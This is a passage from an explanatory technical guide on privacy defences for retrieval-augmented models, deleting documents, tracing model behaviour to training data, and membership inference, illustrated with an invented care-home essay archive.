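Descriptions that identify a person, such as "the only night nurse in the village", are as hard to catch in a retrieval system as before training. Liu and colleagues cite one anonymisation method that still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on emails. Removing names and other identifying terms also reduced the retriever's ability to find relevant documents by up to 35%.

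A developer can go further and replace the whole store with synthetic documents. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model first writes new documents that keep the key information from the originals, then revises them to remove private details. The paper reports answers about as good as those from the original documents, with much less leakage.

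In the care-home case, a synthetic essay might keep "March 2020" and omit the nurse. It might also keep her number, so the developer would still need to search the synthetic text for details from the original. A more basic objection for this archive is that the developer collected the essays because people wrote them, and a synthetic store would replace their reasoning with a model's version of it.

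### Thresholds, public documents and output filters

A similarity threshold excludes passages that are too far from the question. If all embeddings have length 1, the distance d between two of them is related to their cosine similarity by

d² = 2 − 2 × sim

so a maximum distance of 0.8 requires a similarity of at least 0.68. This can block vague requests meant to pull out whatever the store contains. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that thresholds reduced extraction but didn't stop it, and made the system less useful. Liu and colleagues note that in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that reduced copying also lowered the overlap with reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

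A threshold wouldn't protect the nurse, because the son's passage closely matches the question. A threshold strict enough to exclude it would probably exclude every other useful passage too.

Mixing public documents into the store has the same weakness. Bodea and colleagues list mixing as a proposal that few researchers have tested properly. News reports about care-home closures might outrank the son's passage, and then the number would never reach the model. But if the system retrieves five passages and four are news reports, the fifth could still be his, especially if the question mentions a night nurse.

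The system can also summarise passages before the answering model sees them. Zeng and colleagues found that this roughly halved copying when requests were general. But it increased leakage when requests targeted personal details in emails, presumably because a good summary keeps what the question asks for. A summary made for the question about dates would probably drop the nurse's number, but one made for a question about how relatives had contacted the home might keep it.

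Output filters check the finished answer. Liu and colleagues tested one that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B (95% confidence interval 36.7% to 60.8%). A phone number is much shorter than eight words, so this filter would miss it. A filter that looks for phone numbers would be more useful as a second check, in case redaction missed one.

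### Differentially private retrieval

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the output, can also apply to retrieval. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieve a set of documents and have the model answer the question separately from each one. They then count how many answers contain each word. The system releases the k most common words if

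H(k) − H(k+1) > 2

where H(k) is the count for the k-th most common word. Changing one document changes each count by at most 1, so it can't close a gap larger than 2. The program adds random noise to this test, because even the result of the test could reveal something. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the released words, without seeing the documents. If the gap is too small, it answers from its weights alone.

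Suppose the system retrieves 20 essays about the closures. Excluding very common words, "March" appears in 17 of the answers, "2020" in 16, "April" in 5 and the nurse's number in 1. The counts for the second and third words differ by 11, so the system will almost certainly release only "March" and "2020". The user gets the month, and the nurse's number stays private even if the developer never noticed it.

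The method suits facts that many documents share. It can't provide the date this particular home closed, since only one essay includes it. It also suits short answers better than moral advice, because a list of words such as "guilt", "promise" and "safety" would leave out the arguments that made the essays worth storing.

Each answer also weakens the privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe a system that permanently removes documents from the search once they have affected too many answers. This kept ε at about 10 over hundreds of questions, where simpler accounting would have given about 1,000, but even an ε of 10 guarantees almost no privacy.

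Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that a cheaper method can protect a store about as well in practice. They multiply every embedding by the same secret random matrix, which produces a shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves the distances between texts. They compared this with two differentially private methods on a store of European human rights cases, using Qwen3-4B:

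| Protection | Answer quality (F1, out of 100) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 21.3% |
| Noise added to embeddings, ε = 10 | 86.4 | 17.1% |
| Private voting on each token, ε = 10 | 93.5 | 2.9% |
| Random projection | 95.4 | 2.1% |

The same model scored 2.0% for leakage with no store, so random projection removed nearly all the measured leakage. Results with other models were less consistent. On the same cases, random projection lowered a small Llama model's answer quality from 97.2 to 66.7.

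Random projection gives no formal guarantee and may not protect the nurse. It changes which passages the retriever selects but not their text. Because it is designed to keep similar texts close together, the son's passage would probably still rank high for the question about dates, and the model would receive it with the number intact.

The best combination for this archive appears to be redaction, access checks before the search, and a filter for contact details in the answers. This is a judgement, since Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that tested several defences in sequence.

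### Deleting an essay

Suppose the nurse discovers the essay and asks the developer to delete it. Once the developer removes it from the store, new searches can no longer find it. The developer should delete the whole essay rather than individual passages, because if neighbouring chunks overlap by 50 tokens, a number near a boundary appears in two of them, and deleting one chunk leaves the number in the other.

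The embeddings may survive longer, because many search indexes only mark a deleted entry so that searches skip it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker with access to the index could still partly reconstruct deleted text until someone rebuilt the index. Changing the encryption key after deletion left no recoverable text by the study's measure.

Deleting the essay from the store also leaves the weights unchanged, so a model trained on it may still retain the number. The same applies to a retriever or embedding model fine-tuned on the archive.

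Other copies can be harder to find. A cached answer may include the number. So may a conversation that a user left open, and the model can repeat the number there after the essay is removed because it is still in the model's context. Synthetic essays, summaries and test questions based on the original may contain it too. If the developer records which passages the system retrieved for each answer, it can find the affected answers when it receives a deletion request.

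After deleting everything, the developer should ask the original question again in a new conversation, with retrieval on and then off. If the number appears only with retrieval on, another document or a cached copy probably contains it. If it appears with retrieval off and isn't anywhere in the input, the model has probably memorised it. The developer should then try several longer conversations, since a single question can miss a detail that comes out later. Backups and logs may last for months, so the developer should tell the nurse when the last of them will expire.

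## Tracing a change in the model to particular documents

Deleting an essay fixes a problem only if that essay caused it. The nurse could identify the essay that gave her number. More often, a developer starts with a finding, such as a shifted opinion, a recalled passage or a suspiciously high test score, and any of thousands of documents might have caused it.

A document caused a result if a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Retraining without the document tests this directly. Other methods take less compute, but they only estimate the answer or narrow down the candidate documents.

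### Retraining without a source

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the invented archive recommends care homes more often than the original model did. The developer suspects the city writing project, which supplied 2,500 of the 10,000 essays. Retraining without those essays would also give the model a quarter less text, and that alone could change its answers. The developer can make a fairer comparison between the retrained model and one trained without 2,500 other essays, picked at random.

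As in the opinion tests, one run of each kind isn't enough. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can attribute the differences between random seeds to the data. Opinions can also drift when the training text has no slant. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals while training on data that favored none of them. The probabilities rose and fell irregularly, and those that started higher fluctuated more.

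Say the developer trains five models each way with different random seeds. The models without the project's essays recommend a move in 52% of answers on average, and those without random essays do so in 58%. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference is

6 ± 2.31 × √(2²/5 + 2²/5) = 6 ± 2.9 points

The multiplier is 2.31, not the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The project's essays probably raised the rate by between 3 and 9 points. If the difference had been only 2 points, the developer would have needed about nine runs with the essays and nine without just to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

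Testing documents one at a time takes far more runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs across 50 seeds to measure the effects of 50 training examples on GPT-2 small. Testing each of the 10,000 essays with five seeds would take 50,000 runs.

If repeating all of pretraining would cost too much, a developer can repeat only the last part of training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) started from a published checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and repeated its 50-billion-token midtraining stage. They replaced about 0.2% of the text with their own documents and kept everything else in the same order, so the original run served as the control.

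Retraining without a source can also fail to reveal its contribution, because another source may teach the same thing. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned, such as the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact (Poland and Warsaw, for example), plus many that mentioned only one, and trained again. The second model failed on only 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first model knew and Wikipedia supported well. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have inferred the answers from related text. Removal also affected other answers. The first model had wrongly preferred Warsaw to Prague as the Czech capital, but with less text about Warsaw, the second did not.

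### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient on the document, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss changes as that weight changes. ∇L(q) is the same list for the answer. The superscript T means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products, as in cosine similarity. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the importance of directions in which the rest of the training data strongly constrains the weights. A positive score predicts that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

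In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the answer's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Document A's gradient is (1, 3) and document B's is (3, 0.5).

| | Ignoring curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1/4 + 1×3/1 = 3.5 |
| Document B | 2×3 + 1×0.5 = 6.5 | 2×3/4 + 1×0.5/1 = 2 |

Ignoring the curvature ranks the wrong document first. But the curvature matrix, H, would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method, gradient similarity, leaves H out. TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate each layer's part of H using two much smaller matrices.

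The formula also relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models, notably that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it works.

### How well the estimates hold up

Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find with a grammatical feature and confirmed that a model trained on the rest did worse on it. They then checked whether influence scores for the full model were high for the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the feature. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

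Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things involved. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts. The models were small, so the percentages could differ for larger ones, and the researchers trained each model with a single seed.

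In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a fact is harder to trace to its source documents when many documents repeat it. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned the answers only from their documents. When one document stated each fact, the method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

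Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. A document may contain only a few tokens that matter, and if the model already predicts them confidently, the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the ordinary loss gives them little weight. They instead used −log[p/(1 − p)], which cancels that factor, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. Removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest now lowered accuracy by 46%, up from 30%, although most of that gain came from the new loss. The same problem could easily affect the archive, where a writer's verdict may take up one sentence in a thousand words.

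To trace a change in general behaviour, the developer needs a gradient that combines many answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They collected its answers to 44 questions, had a judge score them, and combined their gradients so that harmful and harmless answers counted in opposite directions. Then they removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained with 12 seeds for each condition.

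| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores are clearly informative, since removing the examples that a safety classifier considered most harmful instead made no significant difference. But the fall of 5 points suggests that no small group of examples was responsible, since training on a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the whole effect. A developer looking for the essays behind a shift may likewise find that nearly any of them would have caused it. The most influential examples also varied between models, so scores from one model are only a rough guide to another.

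Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes each document's influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. On a two-billion-parameter model, its predictions for removing a random 1% of the fine-tuning data had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. The predictions got worse as the removed share grew towards 20%. MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, and the calculation must be repeated for each answer. It could still be worthwhile for one important answer, because a single calculation scores all 10,000 essays. Unlike repeated retraining, MAGIC fixes the seed and the data order, so it estimates what this particular model would have done, not what such models do on average.

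*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best overall and that simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. One such baseline is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, BM25 found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts. A sensible procedure is to choose candidate documents using the scores that need little compute, then test them by retraining the model.

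### Searching the training text

If the model has recited a passage, the obvious first step is to search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens that an OLMo model was trained on in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

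The system finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps those with the least common words, about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. In one example, a calculation in the model's answer to a contest problem also appeared in its post-training data.

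A match shows that the model had the chance to learn those words from that document, but not that it did. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. If the model writes "he had twice left the gas on", the daughter's essay is a likely source, but the phrase could also appear in many forum posts. The evidence for a source is stronger when the match is longer and rarer, especially if only one document contains it.

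Failing to find a match proves even less, because small edits can hide a copy, as they can with test questions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but above 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first. It would miss semantic duplicates in the same way. Opinions are even harder to trace, because a model can pick up a preference for care homes from 2,500 essays without repeating a phrase from any of them.

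### Comparing the model before and after

A developer can also look inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 unrelated web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

δ = average of (activations after − activations before)

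They then translated δ into the words it most resembled, and added a magnified copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking from invented documents, δ translated into words such as "culinary". With δ added, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. It identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the clues identified it for 39%, even though it could ask the models 50 questions and the first agent could ask only five.

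The researchers doubt that this carries over to ordinary training. They attribute the trace to overfitting, since every document in these training sets was about the same subject. Mixing in one unrelated web text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace, and when the two were mixed equally, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

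Some of the difference is also unrelated to the subject. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of one model and found that a shared direction made up about half of each version's shift. A developer should therefore subtract the shift from a control run. Even then, the method can reveal that a model was trained on something about care homes, but not which essays were used. It is most useful to someone who has the weights but not the training data.

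### Screening documents before training

It would be better to find the troublesome documents first. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared several ways to do this. The faster ones use a trait direction v, a list of numbers that points from the activations of ordinary text towards those of text showing some trait, such as malice. A document's score is

score = v · (activations on the document's answer − activations on the model's own answer)

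A high score means the document would pull the model towards the trait. If the model already answers that way, the difference is small and so is the score. An even simpler version leaves out the model's own answer.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Simple projection | 57 seconds |
| Projection minus the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |

The time given for the influence function does not include estimating the curvature. But for an archive of 10,000 short texts, even the slowest method would take only a few hours more, so speed matters mainly for larger collections.

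Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by removing high-scoring examples and retraining. The projections worked about as well as influence functions when the training material resembled the test questions. The simple projection sometimes failed completely on faulty solutions to maths problems, which look nothing like malicious advice. This is a serious weakness because a developer reading the training material is least likely to notice documents that don't resemble the harm they cause.

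Training on all of OpenAssistant's volunteer-written English conversations raised a model's score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on the 5% that the simple projection ranked safest raised it to only 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The difference is small, and some of it may come from training on less text. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) offers a harder test for such predictions, with 32 datasets, including real instruction collections with bad examples mixed in at controlled rates.

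Like the opinion tests, screening covers only traits chosen in advance. In the archive, someone could easily misuse a direction for "favours care homes" by removing every high-scoring essay, which would leave only one side of the argument.

### Was the document in the training set at all?

Sometimes people need to know whether a model was trained on a document before they can ask what the document changed. A writer may want to know whether a company trained on her essay, and the company may not say. Membership inference uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the essay to estimate whether it was in the training data.

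The simplest test treats a high probability as a sign of membership. But a plain, predictable essay gets a high probability from any model, whether or not it was in the training data. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model trained without the document:

score = average log p(token) in the model − average log p(token) in the reference

Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

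Early studies reported AUCs of around 0.8. Many of these studies took their training documents from before a model's cutoff date and their non-training documents from after it. The two groups therefore differed in subject and vocabulary, so a test could tell them apart without detecting whether the model had trained on them. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers that didn't use the model beat the best published attacks on several of these benchmarks.

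Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by assigning documents at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. In ordinary single-pass training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. Repetition made detection easier, and for a 44-million-parameter model, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

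Banaei and colleagues' midtraining experiment gives the clearest picture of what a test can achieve. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair went into the training data. These results are for 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in earlier training and the chosen one appeared once:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
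|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.566 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the added documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. About a dozen documents can therefore be enough, but only if the reference is very close and each document has a well-matched outside document.

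The test was less reliable for single documents. With the best reference and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 3.8% of the training documents. If 200 documents in a pool of 100,000 were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document caught 8.8%. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic score caught 52% of StackExchange posts and 5.5% of arXiv papers.

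The test detects more documents when the model has trained on several copies of each. For arXiv papers, it caught about 6% after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs. Under the reweighting described earlier, the model trains on a non-graduate's essay almost nine times, so those writers might be able to prove that the archive included their work. The signal also fades during training. Documents from early in midtraining kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage, and later instruction tuning and reinforcement learning removed little of what remained.

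Training on related documents can make a document more predictable even if the model never trained on it, which can easily mislead the test. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of the training data still became more predictable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Being in the training data added only another 0.023. If a model predicts a writer's essay suspiciously well, it may only have trained on similar essays. To check, she would need to compare the result with comparable work she has never shared.

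### What an outsider can establish

Someone who can only chat with a model has few of these tools. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage without web search or retrieval, that is strong evidence that its training data contained a copy of the passage, but it doesn't identify which copy. A novel may have reached the model through quotations, or an essay through a site that republished it. A writer who planted a unique code in one version before publication would have much better evidence.

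A failed membership test doesn't show that a passage is safe from extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership test results and extractability. An outsider can show that a model's opinions lean one way but can't trace the lean to particular documents.

An outsider with access to token probabilities can run membership tests, but must still find a reference model and matched documents. If the weights are downloadable and the developer has also released the model from before fine-tuning, the outsider can compare the two models' activations too. To show that a source caused a change, someone also needs the training data and, preferably, the means to train the model again.

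### Records a developer should keep

Banaei and colleagues could repeat part of OLMo 2's training only because the Allen Institute for AI had published the data, the seed that fixed its order, and a checkpoint that included the optimiser state (the running averages that help determine the size of each update). The weights alone would not have been enough. MAGIC needs similar records because it must recover the model's state and the batch of text at every step.

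The developer should save the archive's text exactly as the model saw it, after cleaning and splitting, with an identifier linking each piece to its essay and source. The record should include how often and in what order each essay appeared, along with the random seeds, settings and software versions. For reinforcement learning, the developer also has to save the model's attempts and their rewards. It is just as important to save the prompts, sampling settings and judge used for the original finding, because without them nobody can tell whether a retrained model has changed.

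Keeping such records conflicts with requests for deletion. If the nurse asked the developer to erase the essay that gives her number, a saved copy of the training set would still contain the essay. The developer could delete the text and keep only its identifier, its place in the training order and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the text. Anyone who still had the essay could then show that it was in the training set, but nobody could repeat the original run exactly.
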